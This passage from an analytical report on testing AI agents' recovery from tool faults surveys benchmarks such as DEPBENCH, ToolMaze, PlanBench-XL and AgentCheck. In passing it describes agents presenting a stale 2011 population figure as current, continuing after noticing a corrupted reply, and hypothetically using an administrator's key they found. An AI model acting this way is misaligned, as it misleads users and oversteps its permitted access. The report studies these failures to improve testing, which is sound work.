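*BUMP* provides the breakage but no hidden tests for judging a repair. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, added these in DEPBENCH, a benchmark for coding agents that covers five software ecosystems. They started from 4,660 updates that a bot had proposed and human developers had completed. They split each one into the version change, the developers' repair and the changed tests, and kept the 203 tasks that gave the right result in all four of these combinations:

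| Library version | Code | Tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | Original | Pass |
| New | Original | Held-out | Fail |
| New | Developers' repair | Held-out | Pass |
| Old | Developers' repair | Held-out | Fail |

The original project has to pass, or a later failure might be unrelated to the update. It has to fail with the new library, or there is nothing to repair, as in the runs by Kaynar and colleagues where the truncation fault changed nothing. The developers' repair shows that a solution exists. That repair is also run with the old library because otherwise an agent might pass without doing the update.

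The agent gets the working project and an instruction to upgrade the library, but is not told what will break. Luo and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness, once per task. The best, GPT-5.5 in the Copilot CLI harness, solved 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%). The same model solved only 70 in the Claude Code harness. All ten combinations failed the same 65 tasks. Newer models may do better. Luo and colleagues used some newer models to classify the failures but did not test them on the tasks.

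The most common problem, in 36.5% of failed runs, was an incomplete repair. For example, when a library for the code-hosting service GitLab switched its identifiers to a larger integer type, two agents updated the code that calls GitLab but left a helper function that converted the identifiers back to the old type. In 31.5% of failed runs the repaired code ran but did the wrong thing, and in 28.6% the agent had misdiagnosed the problem. A run could have more than one of these problems. Running tests was often not enough to catch them. In the Claude Code harness, GPT-5.5 ran tests or a build in 193 of its 203 runs and failed 133 tasks, so at least 123 of the failed runs included tests or a build.

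The score also depends on what the hidden tests check. The best combination solved 42% of the 156 tasks whose tests directly check the behaviour of the upgraded software, and 72% of the other 47, where the developers had changed only test data or setup. Those 47 tasks may be easier, but some of the difference could come from weaker tests that let incomplete repairs through.

### Repairing the code and repairing the run

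In all these benchmarks, the result is a change to the code, which Monperrus calls behavioural repair. State repair changes a running program's condition, including its data, inputs and surroundings. Examples include restarting a component, returning to a saved checkpoint and switching to an alternative service. Monperrus also mentions a system that monitors a video game and puts Mario back on the ground if he gets stuck in mid-air.

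An agent's recovery is usually closer to state repair than to program repair. When the confirmation for renewal 23 is lost, the agent has to get the customer's account into the right state from whatever state it is in, without being able to rewrite the payment service.

State repair needs an oracle that works during the run, and Monperrus points out that this rules out test suites. A system can still use general rules (such as that the program must not crash), conditions checked as it runs, or patterns learned from normal behaviour. In the renewal job, one condition to check is that no customer has more than one charge for the same renewal.

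*Automatic Recovery from Runtime Failures* (Carzaniga, Gorla and colleagues, 2013) describes ARMOR, a state repair system for Java programs. ARMOR relies on the fact that libraries often offer several ways to do the same thing. Someone first lists which library calls are equivalent. ARMOR then saves the program's state before each call that has an alternative. If the call fails, ARMOR restores the saved state, replaces the call with an equivalent one and continues. If none of the alternatives works, it passes the error on to the program.

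For example, the clocks in São Paulo went forward at midnight on 16 October 2011, so the day began at 1:00. One call in the date library JodaTime crashed trying to return 00:00 as the start of the day, but another call for the start of the day worked. Across four applications, ARMOR kept the program fully working for between 19% and 48% of the faults that caused failures.

ARMOR can act only on detected failures. If JodaTime had returned the wrong date without an error, and no other check had caught it, ARMOR would have done nothing. Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo effects outside the program, such as a completed payment. *Automatic Workarounds* (Carzaniga, Gorla and colleagues, 2015) describes a related system for web pages that overcame about 100 of nearly 150 known faults. The system relies on users to report failures and assumes that rerunning code in the browser does no harm on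 the server. An agent renewing subscriptions overnight can't count on either condition.

### What carries over to tests of agents

To test recovery from the lost confirmation, a tester could save a simulated payment service just before charge 23, so that every run starts from the same point. The tester could then complete the renewal by hand despite the fault, to prove that there is a permitted way to do it. The agent should not see the checks on the payment ledger, and the harness developers should not see all the kinds of fault in advance.

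Repair tools have an easier job than agents in some respects, because they start with a failing test or a written issue that shows something is wrong. A high score on SWE-bench is therefore evidence that a model can diagnose and repair a reported fault, but not that it would have noticed the fault by itself.

Repair tools can also fail without doing harm. Smith and colleagues ran GenProg 20 times on each repair problem, each time on a fresh copy of the program. Only 25.9% of the runs produced a patch that passed the tests the tool had been given, but 45.9% of the problems got at least one such patch. An agent that charges customers can't make 20 attempts and keep the best one.

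## How self-adaptive software is tested when its surroundings change

An agent that renews subscriptions overnight has to keep working while the payment service slows down, recovers and slows down again. Engineers have developed self-adaptive software for conditions like these since the late 1990s. Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, describes it as software that can meet its goals despite change and uncertainty, with little or no human help. Such software has two parts. The managed system does the work users want, such as serving web pages. The managing system, or controller, watches the managed system and its surroundings and adjusts the managed system when necessary.

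### The loop inside a controller

The standard design for a controller is MAPE-K, which came out of IBM's research in the early 2000s. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. Suppose a news site aims to answer requests within one second, and a big story quadruples its traffic. The controller monitors the site through probes, which measure an average response time of four seconds. It analyses the readings against the one-second goal and finds that every server is running, so the load must be the problem. It then plans a response, choosing to start two more servers rather than send pages without images. It executes the plan and begins again with fresh readings. All four stages draw on shared knowledge, which includes the goal, a model of the running servers and the possible adaptations.

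An agent has a similar loop:

| Part of the loop | News site | Renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Probes measure response times. | The harness passes tool replies to the model. |
| Analyse | The controller compares the readings with the goal. | The model judges whether a reply fits the task so far. |
| Plan | The controller picks an adaptation. | The model chooses to retry, look up the payment, try another route or stop. |
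| Execute | The controller starts servers. | The harness runs the tool call. |
| Knowledge | Goals, a model of the site, possible adaptations | Instructions, the run's history, the agent's notes, what the model learned in training |

The table helps locate a failure. If the harness cuts off long replies and the missing part contains a warning, the failure is in monitoring, and a better model may not help.

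Ordinary work and repair are harder to separate in an agent than in self-adaptive software, which weakens the comparison. Testers can switch off the news site's controller and measure how the site performs without it, which shows how much the controller contributes. In an agent, the same language model does the ordinary work and most of the repair, so testers can switch off the harness's automatic retries but not the repair the model does itself.

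### Measures from control theory

Control theory is the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. Villegas, Müller and colleagues (2011) adapted its measures to software in *A Framework for Evaluating Quality-Driven Self-Adaptive Software Systems*. For example, suppose the news site's new servers take two minutes to start, and the controller runs its loop every 30 seconds. If its knowledge leaves out the servers that are still starting, it will order two more on each pass and will have ordered eight by the time the first two are ready.

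Settling time is how long the system takes to reach the desired state, which here means responding within one second. Villegas and colleagues note that people also call it recovery time or healing time. In control theory, overshoot is how far a quantity passes its target, here by six unnecessary servers. Villegas and colleagues use the word more broadly for the excess resources an adaptation consumes. Stability is whether repeated adaptations bring the system closer to its goal. The system is unstable if the controller detects eight idle servers, shuts them all down and then has to start again. Robustness is whether the system still settles accurately, quickly and without much waste under unforeseen conditions.

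An agent can overshoot for the same reason as this controller. If the payment lookup keeps returning an outdated "unpaid" for a minute, an agent that retries the charge after every lookup may charge the customer several times. Surplus servers cost a little money until the controller shuts them down, but duplicate charges remain until someone refunds them. Overshoot in agents therefore has to include harmful actions as well as wasted steps.

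Two further properties in the framework matter for agents. Termination means that an adaptation ends even if it does not reach the desired state. An agent that has run out of permitted ways to reach its goal should likewise stop. Consistency means that an adaptation leaves the system intact. One way to ensure this is to undo a failed adaptation completely, but an agent often can't do that after it has charged a customer.

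Researchers rarely used these measures at the time. Of the 16 systems that Villegas and colleagues analysed in detail, four addressed settling time, four overshoot, two stability and one robustness.

### Timing a recovery

To time an agent's recovery, a tester has to find where in the trajectory the fault begins, where the agent first notices it, and where normal progress resumes. Suppose the agent handles each renewal with three tool calls, which look up the price, charge the customer and update the record. At step 40, as the agent starts on renewal 14, the payment service starts reading amounts as cents instead of dollars. The agent charges two customers a hundredth of the right price. At step 46 it checks the day's takings and sees they are too low. It finds the cause, collects the missing money and starts on renewal 16 at step 55.

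| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 46 − 40 | 6 steps |
| Repair time | 55 − 46 | 9 steps |
| Total recovery time | 55 − 40 | 15 steps |

The agent finishes at step 129, compared with step 120 in a clean run. A pass-or-fail score would show only that all 40 customers had paid the right amount by the end. It would leave out the two wrong charges, the nine extra steps and the six steps the agent took to notice the problem.

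Total recovery time can also hide differences between agents. Suppose a second agent notices the same fault only at step 52, but corrects everything in three steps with a bulk tool. Its total is also 15 steps. It makes four wrong charges instead of two, but it also gets further through the list before correcting them, so it finishes at step 123. With a limit of 125 steps, the second agent would pass and the first would fail, even though the first put fewer customers at risk. To improve, the second agent should check its charges more often, while the first needs a faster way to correct them.

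Recovery is harder to time for an agent than for a website. Probes can read a site's response time continuously, and the site has recovered when that time meets the goal again. An agent may never say that it has noticed anything, as in some of the recoveries that Duan and colleagues catalogued. In those cases the tester can measure the total recovery time but not the detection delay. The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as normal progress, for example two correct renewals in a row at the pace of the clean control run.

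Runs in which the agent never recovers have no recovery time, so if the tester leaves them out, an agent that recovers only from easy faults will look fast. A better measure is the share of all faulted runs that recover within a fixed number of steps. ToolMaze, the test by Zhu and colleagues, reports a recovery cost in addition to success.

Recovery time also determines how much of a long run is productive. One of the systems that Villegas and colleagues reviewed restarts the smallest failed part of a program first, and larger parts only if that doesn't help. Its developers measured availability, which is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to recover. If an agent makes 100 steps of normal progress between surprises and takes 15 steps to recover from each, its availability is 100/115, or 87%. Halving either the recovery time or the number of surprises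 raises this to 93%. But the formula assumes that every recovery succeeds, so availability has to be reported alongside the recovery rate.

### Test systems that researchers share

Comparing two controllers is easiest if both manage the same software and meet the same faults. *mRUBiS* (Vogel, 2018) provides a simulated online marketplace of many shops for this purpose. In each round of a test, the simulator first injects problems, for instance by removing a component to imitate a crash. It then calculates the marketplace's utility, a score for how well it is doing, to see how far the problems have lowered it. Next, the controller runs while the simulator times it. Finally, the simulator checks whether any problems remain and calculates the utility again.

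Measuring utility before and after gives credit for partial recovery. If a crash lowers the score from 100 to 80 and the controller brings it back to 95, it has recovered three quarters of the loss. For the renewal agent, the score could give one point for each correct renewal and subtract ten for each duplicate charge. Changing the penalty from ten points to two may change which of two agents ranks higher, so the tester should set the penalty before seeing the results.

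In mRUBiS, the controller works directly on a model of the marketplace that the simulator keeps up to date. Researchers can therefore concentrate on analysis and planning without having to connect a controller to running software, which is difficult. But the controller also gets an accurate picture of the marketplace. An agent rarely has an accurate picture of its environment, so a comparable test for agents would have to make some tool replies incomplete or wrong.

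Other shared systems simulate a news site, a network of sensors or an underwater vehicle. *How do we Evaluate Self-adaptive Software Systems?*, by Gerostathopoulos, Vogel and colleagues, reviews how researchers used such systems in 82 studies from the field's main conference between 2011 and 2020. In 32 studies, the managed system was a simulation or emulation, and in 21 it was only a model. Another 21 used a real implementation, and eight used an application with real users. The data on users and surroundings were even less realistic, being synthetic in 99 of the studies' 140 experiments, emulated in 28 and from the real world in 13.

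The share of studies that compared a new method with at least one alternative rose from about half in 2011 to 93% in 2020. But only 19 of the 140 experiments used a statistical test, and only nine of the 82 studies published everything needed to repeat their experiments. Of the 267 outcome measures that Gerostathopoulos and colleagues counted, 127 concerned time and 13 concerned reliability. The field therefore offers test designs that agent researchers can borrow, but much less evidence about how well adaptation works in real use.

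### When the controller's readings are wrong

A controller can also fail because its readings are wrong. *Robustness-Driven Resilience Evaluation of Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Cámara, de Lemos and colleagues, 2015) tested this on commercial software that collects data from wind towers and solar panels. When devices respond slowly, the controller can poll them less often or start more polling processes.

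Each probe sends the controller short messages containing a time, a variable's name and its value. Cámara and colleagues altered these messages in many ways, such as deleting the value, changing the variable's name, or replacing a number with one just outside the valid range. They tested each applicable change separately for each probe and each controller phase (analysing, planning or executing). Of the 275 tests, 152 exposed a failure. In nearly all of these failures, the controller stored a wrong value or stopped updating the value, and carried on without reporting an error. Only completely empty (null) messages raised an error inside the controller.

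To measure how much these failures mattered, Cámara and colleagues slowed down a quarter of the data streams until performance fell below the minimum, and ran each faulty scenario 30 times. They restored the starting state before every run so that damage from one could not affect the next. From the recordings, they built a probabilistic model of each scenario and calculated the chance that performance would recover within 100 seconds. That chance was 100% with correct readings, at most 46% when the queue length readings were malformed while the controller was planning, and at least 69% when they were malformed during execution.

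When another probe, which reports whether the queues are growing, sent malformed readings, performance still recovered in at least 89% of cases. But the controller started too many polling processes, so the chance of staying within the cost limit fell from 100% to 18% or less, a drop that measuring performance alone would not have shown.

For agents, these results suggest injecting a second fault while the agent is dealing with the first. In the renewal job, the tester could drop the confirmation for payment 23 and then make the payment lookup return an outdated "unpaid". Most tests inject only the first fault, so an agent can pass by trusting the lookup. The tester would need three versions of the run: one without faults, one with only the lost confirmation, and one with both faults. The difference between the last two shows how much the agent's recovery depends on accurate information.

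The experiment is limited because the controller was a research version, although the software it managed was commercial. Cámara and colleagues also looked only for failures within a single pass of the loop, so they could not detect a controller that repeatedly overcorrects. Such patterns have more time to develop in long agent runs.

### How many random tests are enough

A tester can't try every combination of faults and timings. Mandrioli and Maggio (2020), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, draw tests at random and calculate how much can be inferred about future runs from the worst result. One of their test systems is a simulated service for chronically ill patients. It analyses a patient's data and may then change a drug dose or send an ambulance. Several providers offer each of these functions, and any provider can fail.

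The controller gives each provider a weight between 1 and 1,000 and sends it requests in proportion to that weight. Each success adds 50 to the weight and each failure subtracts 50. Because the weight never falls below 1, a failing provider still gets an occasional request, which lets the controller detect when it is working again. An agent that stops using a tool after one outage can't detect the tool's recovery in this way.

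Mandrioli and Maggio ran 500 tests with random requests and failures, and recorded the average number of attempts per request in each. The worst average was 2.081. They then used a result from control theory known as scenario theory, which in this case comes down to a short formula:

β = (1 − ε)^n

Here n is the number of tests and ε is the largest share of future runs allowed to be worse than the worst one tested. If the true share were larger than ε, the chance of all n random tests missing those runs would be at most β. With n = 500 and ε = 0.02, β is about 0.00004, so Mandrioli and Maggio could say with 99.996% confidence that at least 98% of runs average no more than 2.081 attempts per request. With 250 tests, the confidence would have been 99.36%.

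The bound is not a maximum, so later runs can still be worse. After 225 tests, the worst average was 1.848, and the formula already gave about 99% confidence that at least 98% of runs would do no worse. The next test raised the worst average to 2.081. This is consistent with the earlier bound, which allowed for up to 2% of runs to exceed 1.848.

The same formula works for agents. If an agent recovers in all of 299 random faulted runs, the tester can be 95% confident that it recovers at least 99% of the time. If it recovers in all of 100 runs and the slowest recovery takes 40 steps, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 97% of runs recover within 40 steps. If even one run fails to recover, the formula gives no useful limit on recovery time, because the worst result is then a failure. The tester would have to estimate the failure rate in the ordinary way.

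Methods can also rank differently by worst case than by average. In a second experiment, Mandrioli and Maggio had four controllers adjust a video encoder on the same 160 sports videos. One controller's average error in picture quality was less than half another's (0.0135 against 0.0315), but its worst error was slightly larger (0.178 against 0.169). For a payment agent, a rare but expensive failure may matter more than its average performance.

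These guarantees hold only if the tests are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as future runs. If a tester draws 299 timeouts at random times, the 99% applies to timeouts, not to other changes such as a payment service changing its currency unit.

### Changes that nobody listed

Mandrioli and Maggio acknowledge that self-adaptive software is supposed to handle circumstances its designers did not foresee, but someone has to define the circumstances in order to test it. mRUBiS likewise needs a piece of code to inject each type of problem. Gerostathopoulos and colleagues found 132 representations of uncertainty in the experiments they reviewed, and the most common kind was values fixed in advance. About half concerned the system's surroundings, and only nine concerned people.

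In *Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems*, Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021) first asked researchers to define uncertainty. Of 53 people, 25 described it as a lack of knowledge about the system or its surroundings when engineers design it, and 11 as unpredictable situations during operation. Nearly all thought that engineers should prepare for uncertainty during design and leave the rest for the system to resolve while it runs. Researchers disagree, however, about how far adaptation can go.

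In a second survey, 15 of 51 researchers said that self-adaptive systems can deal only with anticipated changes, and 36 disagreed. The sceptics argued that a system can notice and handle only the changes it was built to monitor and handle. The majority's view is an opinion about what engineers could build, and experiments that define the uncertainty in advance do little to test it.

Part of the disagreement may come from what "unanticipated" means. The controller in the patient service works without a list of reasons why a provider might fail. Whether the cause is a power cut or a software bug, the provider's weight falls and its requests go elsewhere. Restarting a failed component also fixes many problems that nobody has diagnosed. A general response can therefore deal with an unforeseen cause if the effect shows up in something the controller measures. The sceptics' argument applies to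 changes such as every provider of drug doses starting to return amounts in a different unit. All the requests would appear to succeed, the weights would keep rising, and switching providers would not help.

A self-adaptive system with a language model in its loop is not limited to a fixed list of responses. If a payment service starts to expect amounts in cents instead of dollars, an agent can read the new documentation, write a conversion and correct the earlier charges, even if no designer planned for the change. It can also notice, without a probe for that error, that a 12-dollar payment is odd for a 1,200-dollar subscription. But agents may not use this ability. When Kaynar and colleagues denied agents a permission, the agents rarely found another route.

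It is also hard to know whether a change is new to a language model. A designer's list shows what a conventional controller can do, but a model may have read about thousands of outages and interface changes in training. A test that renames a field in a well-known payment service may measure memory. Success with an invented service that has invented rules would be better evidence that the agent can work out what has changed. The tester should also report two sets of results, one for faults that the harness has rules for and one for faults that it doesn't. If automatic retries clear every timeout in one step but the agent needs 15 steps to deal with a changed unit, readers learn little about either from an average of the two.

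An agent that can invent its own responses can also invent harmful ones. Hezavehi's 2025 essay finds that most methods for choosing an adaptation consider only its expected benefit. Some also consider the resources it uses, such as time or energy, but few consider its risk. Designers can judge in advance whether an action on a fixed list is safe, such as restarting a server, but they can't do this for an action the agent thinks of during the run, such as using an administrator's key it has found. A test of unforeseen changes therefore has to record everything the agent altered, including things unrelated to the fault.

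## Experiments that make tools fail

Researchers can test an AI agent by tampering with what it reads, much as Cámara and colleagues did with a controller. Software placed between the agent and its tools intercepts chosen calls and returns a failure or a wrong answer. Several groups published tests of this kind in 2026. In ToolMaze, which Zhu and colleagues released in June, the researchers work out every route to a correct result before the agent starts.

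### How ToolMaze builds a task and breaks it

ToolMaze has 270 simulated tools, each written by hand to imitate a real service. Some fetch information, such as a weather report, while others convert it or act on it by sending an email or booking a flight. The tools look up their replies in fixed tables, so every agent gets the same reply to the same call.

Zhu and colleagues work out the solutions to each task before writing the user's request. A language model first links tools into a graph, in which an arrow from one tool to another means that the second needs the first one's output. Software then lists all the routes through the graph that complete the task. Next, a model writes the request, and another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone. If the reconstruction doesn't match, they discard the task. Because they know all the routes, they can tell whether an agent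 was justified in stopping or stopped while another route existed.

There are 100 tasks at each of four levels of complexity:

| Level | Shape of the task graph | Average length in steps | Routes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single chain with no alternatives | 5.3 | 1 |
| 2 | A chain in which another tool, or a few tools together, can replace one step | 5.8 | 2 |
| 3 | A chain in which a different series of tools can replace a whole series | 6.7 | 2 |
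| 4 | A longer chain with several such choices | 11.0 | 6 |

Agents attempt each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault, which are either announced or silent and either temporary or permanent. An announced fault gives an error message, such as "too many requests" for a temporary fault or "tool permanently removed" for a permanent one. For the silent faults, a language model wrote replies that look normal in form but contain errors, such as a negative price or a confirmed booking without a booking number. A temporary fault, whether announced or silent, affects only the first call, so the agent can get past it by calling the tool again.

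If an agent can get a share price from either of two services, for example, Zhu and colleagues break whichever one it calls first and leave the other working. If they broke one in advance, some agents would happen to choose the other and never meet the fault, a problem that complicated the results of Kaynar and colleagues and of Kraishan. At level 4, each group of equivalent tools has its own fault, so a run can contain several. An agent can still miss a fault by giving up before reaching it.

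### Three measures of recovery

The first measure is the success rate, the share of all runs that end correctly. If a permanent fault blocks the only way to finish the task, a run ends correctly when the agent stops and reports that it can't finish.

The recovery rate is the share of runs with an encountered fault in which the agent retried successfully, took another route or rightly stopped, even if something else went wrong later. Unlike the conditional recovery rate, it includes tasks that the agent would have failed without the fault. For example, the open model Qwen3.5 397B recovered from 78% of announced temporary faults but completed only 42% of those tasks, the same share as without faults.

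The third measure, recovery cost, is meant to show wasted effort. For a successful run it is

cost = 1 − c\*/c

where c is the number of tool calls the agent made from the fault to the end, and c\* is the smallest number that would have been enough. An agent that takes five calls where four would do has a cost of 0.2. A run that meets the fault and fails has a cost of 1, and a run that never meets the fault has a cost of 0.

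The cost measure is hard to interpret because it averages extra calls in successful recoveries with failed runs. Under silent permanent faults, Qwen3.5 397B had a lower cost than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (69% versus 92%), mainly because it often failed before reaching the broken tool. Qwen succeeded in only 2% of those runs and Claude in 6%. Since every failed run that meets the fault has a cost of 100%, Qwen can have met the fault in at most 71% of its runs. It would be better to report the extra calls in successful recoveries separately from the share of runs that failed.

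### What happened when the tools failed

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, first with a standard prompt and then with a prompt that included a general warning. The warning said that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and told the agent to check whether replies made sense and to stop and report if no tool could do a required step. These are the success rates for four of the models, with the standard prompt and then with the warning:

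| Model | No fault | Announced, temporary | Announced, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% → 76% | 27% → 40% | 6% → 28% | 6% → 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% → 65% | 30% → 43% | 7% → 43% | 9% → 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 68% → 71% | 35% → 47% | 12% → 26% | 10% → 20% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 42% | 42% → 49% | 19% → 24% | 3% → 10% | 2% → 6% |

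Once Claude had the warning, it did about as well with announced temporary faults as with no faults. Silent temporary faults severely hurt performance, although the agent can fix both kinds by calling the tool again. Finding another route therefore can't be what made these tasks hard. In most cases the agent presumably didn't notice the wrong value or didn't think it mattered. In one example from the paper, a model recognised that a reply was corrupted but went on to the next tool anyway.

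The effect of the warning suggests that the stronger models could detect many of these faults but didn't look for them. A company can easily add such a warning to its agent's instructions, so a carefully set up agent would probably do better than the 6%. But even with the warning, Claude failed about three quarters of the runs with silent faults.

The warning may also make agents reject correct replies. Zhu and colleagues say they used it only in runs with faults, so they didn't measure how often this happens. In Kraishan's test, which was not about warnings, agents reported problems in more than a quarter of trials without an injected fault. A false alarm could lead a renewal agent to make an unnecessary second charge.

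Some of the improvement also comes from telling agents that they may stop. The standard prompt instructs agents to complete every sub-task and doesn't mention stopping, yet stopping is the only correct response when a permanent fault blocks a level 1 task. On level 1 tasks with silent permanent faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 5% of the time under the standard prompt and 54% with the warning. This gain accounts for about half of its overall improvement under such faults.

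With the standard prompt and an announced permanent fault, Claude succeeded on 6% of tasks at level 1, where it had to stop, and on 55% at level 2, where it could switch to an equivalent tool. It succeeded on 23% at level 3 and 24% at level 4. Agents can often replace one tool with another, but they have more trouble replacing a series of steps or accepting that the task is impossible.

The effect of these differences on long tasks depends on which faults an agent meets. With the warning, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of announced temporary faults and 28% of silent temporary ones. If an agent met a fault on one step in a hundred and made no other mistakes, its 50% horizon in the step model would be about 370 steps with only announced temporary faults and 96 steps with only silent ones. None of the tests in this section measures how common each kind is in real use, so we can't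 tell from them where between those numbers an actual agent would fall.

### Does recovery improve with model size?

Zhu and colleagues report that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success does. For the six open-weight models in their test, they fitted a straight line to each measure against the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For every tenfold increase in parameters, success on tasks without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88.

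If this held generally, it would matter for forecasts, because horizons measured on tests without faults would grow much faster than horizons in real use. But the data cover only six models, from four developers who trained them differently. The best check within the data is to compare two models from the same family. Qwen3.5 397B is eleven times as large as Qwen3.5 35B, but it did barely better. It succeeded on 42.0% of tasks without faults, compared with 41.5% for the smaller model, and their average recovery rates with the standard prompt were 29.6% and 29.5%. The slopes therefore come largely from differences between developers' models, and size may not be what causes them.

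The recovery rate also had less room to rise. It averages results for announced temporary faults, from which most of the six models already recovered most of the time, with results for silent faults, from which they almost never recovered. Such an average can change slowly even if agents are improving on faults of intermediate difficulty.

Under the standard prompt, eight of the nine models succeeded in only 2% to 12% of runs with silent faults, although they succeeded in 42% to 77% of runs without faults. Being good at ordinary tasks did not make these models good at catching wrong replies. The data don't show whether recovery is falling behind over time, which would require running the same test on successive releases from one developer.

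### Other ways to break a tool

An earlier test, *Hell or High Water* (2025), had agents search more than 4,000 functions and made some of the functions fail, but kept every task solvable. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in a simulated shop with 1,665 tools. The agent can't see all the tools at once, so it searches for them by describing the information it has or wants. Each of the 327 tasks needs at least five tool calls. The benchmark blocks a route to completing the task by returning a broken or misleading substitute for a tool the agent needs, but always leaves at least one other route that works.

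GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks without blocking, around 30% when blocking left only one route, and 11.4% when that remaining route was the longest. Long routes are probably harder even when nothing breaks, since accuracy without blocking also generally fell as the shortest solution got longer. The last drop therefore may not be due only to a failure to replan. A control run in which the long route was the only one from the start would separate the effect of route length from the effect of having to replan.

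In failed runs with blocking, 71.1% of useless calls came when the agent had already found a tool that would have advanced the task. Liu and colleagues also tested telling an agent to keep exploring whenever it was about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than five percentage points.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared giving agents extra rounds of interaction with telling them what was wrong. Its test, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks with five kinds of fault, including outdated documentation, timeouts and contradictory sources. Software checked that each task had a working recovery path, and people reviewed the tasks. The best of twelve models solved 51.3%. On a sample of 200 tasks, Tian and colleagues then gave five models a second chance after a failure. Ten more rounds of interaction raised accuracy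 by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short description of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points.

These results suggest that agents fail to recover mainly because they don't diagnose the problem correctly, rather than because they try too little. After the first failed call, the agents in ToolBench-X most often called the same tool again, but models that did this more were not consistently more accurate. Retrying can fix a timeout but not outdated documentation, so an agent has to know which problem it faces. In real use, nobody tells the agent that it has failed or why, so it would have to notice the failure by itself before better diagnosis could help. The gain from the description is therefore an upper limit on what better diagnosis could achieve in this test.

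*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds faults to existing benchmarks and sets in advance how the agent must respond to them. In some runs the original tool still works and a retry is enough. In others that tool stays blocked for the whole run, so the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In the rest, every route stays blocked, and the agent should hand the task to a person. Without this control, a tester can't tell whether an agent that kept retrying showed good judgement or was lucky that the fault went away.

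The runs that left no way to complete the task were used only for training. The existing benchmarks cannot reward an agent for correctly stopping, so the published scores do not measure whether agents recognise an impossible task. When the task could still be completed, performance fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The one exception and some of the smallest drops are within the noise.

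To improve recovery, Chen and colleagues also gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, notes on which tools could replace each other, when to retry or stop, and how often earlier runs had recovered from each kind of error. On shop tasks it had not trained on, the notes raised its success rate under faults from 20.1% to 36.9%. Training the model to recover, without the notes at test time, raised that rate to 26.4%, and combining the two raised it to 40.8%. Success without faults stayed at about 64% throughout. Recovery can therefore improve a good deal while ordinary ability stays the same, which we would not expect from the model size comparison alone. Much of the improvement was specific to the shop tasks, though, as training alone added only 2.7 points on airline tasks.

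The simplest design rejects tool calls at random. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this in a test where agents fill gaps in a timetable under various constraints. It rejected 0%, 10% or 30% of calls, and performance fell as the rate rose, particularly on longer and harder tasks. Because a simple retry loop eventually gets past such faults, the experiment can't show whether agents find another route. It also covered only one model and one kind of timetable.

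*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) changes as little as possible between two runs. It first runs the agent with working tools and records every reply. It then reruns the agent, answering its calls from the recording but altering one reply. If the agent starts making different calls, those go to the real tools. The tester can add a safeguard to the agent and run it a third time with the same fault to see whether the safeguard helps.

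In one of the 120 scenarios, a user asks for India's current population. The tool normally returns about 1.43 billion for 2024, but the altered reply gives 1.21 billion from the 2011 census and includes the year. Three of five agents presented the 2011 figure as current. The other two noticed the year and gave the recent figure.

This method works well for finding out how a particular fault affects a particular agent, but less well when the agent's actions have lasting effects. If the agent charges a customer in the first run and takes a different path in the second, the second run may make another real charge. Mazumder and Lia therefore recommend the method for tools that only read information and for isolated test systems.

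### Are silent faults harder than announced ones?

Liu and colleagues ran the best comparison of visible and silent faults. They blocked the same tools in each condition and varied only what the replacements did. The replacements gave an error message, returned a useless value without an error, or did a related but different job. All four models they compared did worst when the failure was silent. Agents also tried to pass values from unreliable tools into later calls more often when failures were silent (12.0% of calls) than when they were announced (9.7%). The test environment rejected those calls, which gave the agents a clue that a real service usually wouldn't provide.

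Most of the other evidence agrees, but there is an important exception:

| Test | What a pass requires | Announced faults | Silent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues | A retry, another route or a justified stop | 81% temporary, 38% permanent | 28% temporary, 18% permanent |
| AgentCheck, Mazumder and Lia | Usually, admitting the problem | 8.6 to 10 passes out of 10 | 4.2 to 5.2 passes out of 10 |
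| PlanBench-XL, Liu and colleagues | The right answer | Higher for all four models | Lower for all four models |
| Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues | A completed task | 6% to 15% | 21% to 34% |

The ToolMaze figures are average recovery rates with the warning. The AgentCheck figures are averages over five agents for each type of fault. The Bench2Robust figures are for Qwen3-4B without the notes or the training.

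In Bench2Robust, silent faults did less damage than announced ones, probably because an announced fault there stops the call, while a silent fault lets the call go through and changes only the reply. Suppose the renewal agent charges a customer 1,200 dollars and the reply wrongly gives the amount as 1,350. If the agent ignores the reply, the customer has still paid the right price and the run passes. But if the call times out instead and the agent doesn't retry, the renewal never happens. In ToolMaze, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues deliberately corrupted values that later tools needed, so an agent that ignored the fault usually went wrong.

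On ToolBench-X, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the tasks with timeouts and other execution failures and 73% of those in which a tool returned its answer in an unexpected format. This is weak evidence of a second exception, because a changed format is hardly a silent fault in the sense used here. The correct value is still there, and the agent only has to extract it. Tian and colleagues also assigned each kind of fault only to tasks it suited, so the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty.

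Silent faults are therefore harder to notice, as Kraishan also found when measuring noticing separately, and harder to recover from when later work depends on the wrong value. An announced fault can still do more damage to a run if it blocks a necessary action and the agent doesn't retry it. A forecast should account for both how likely an agent is to notice a fault and how likely an unnoticed fault is to matter.

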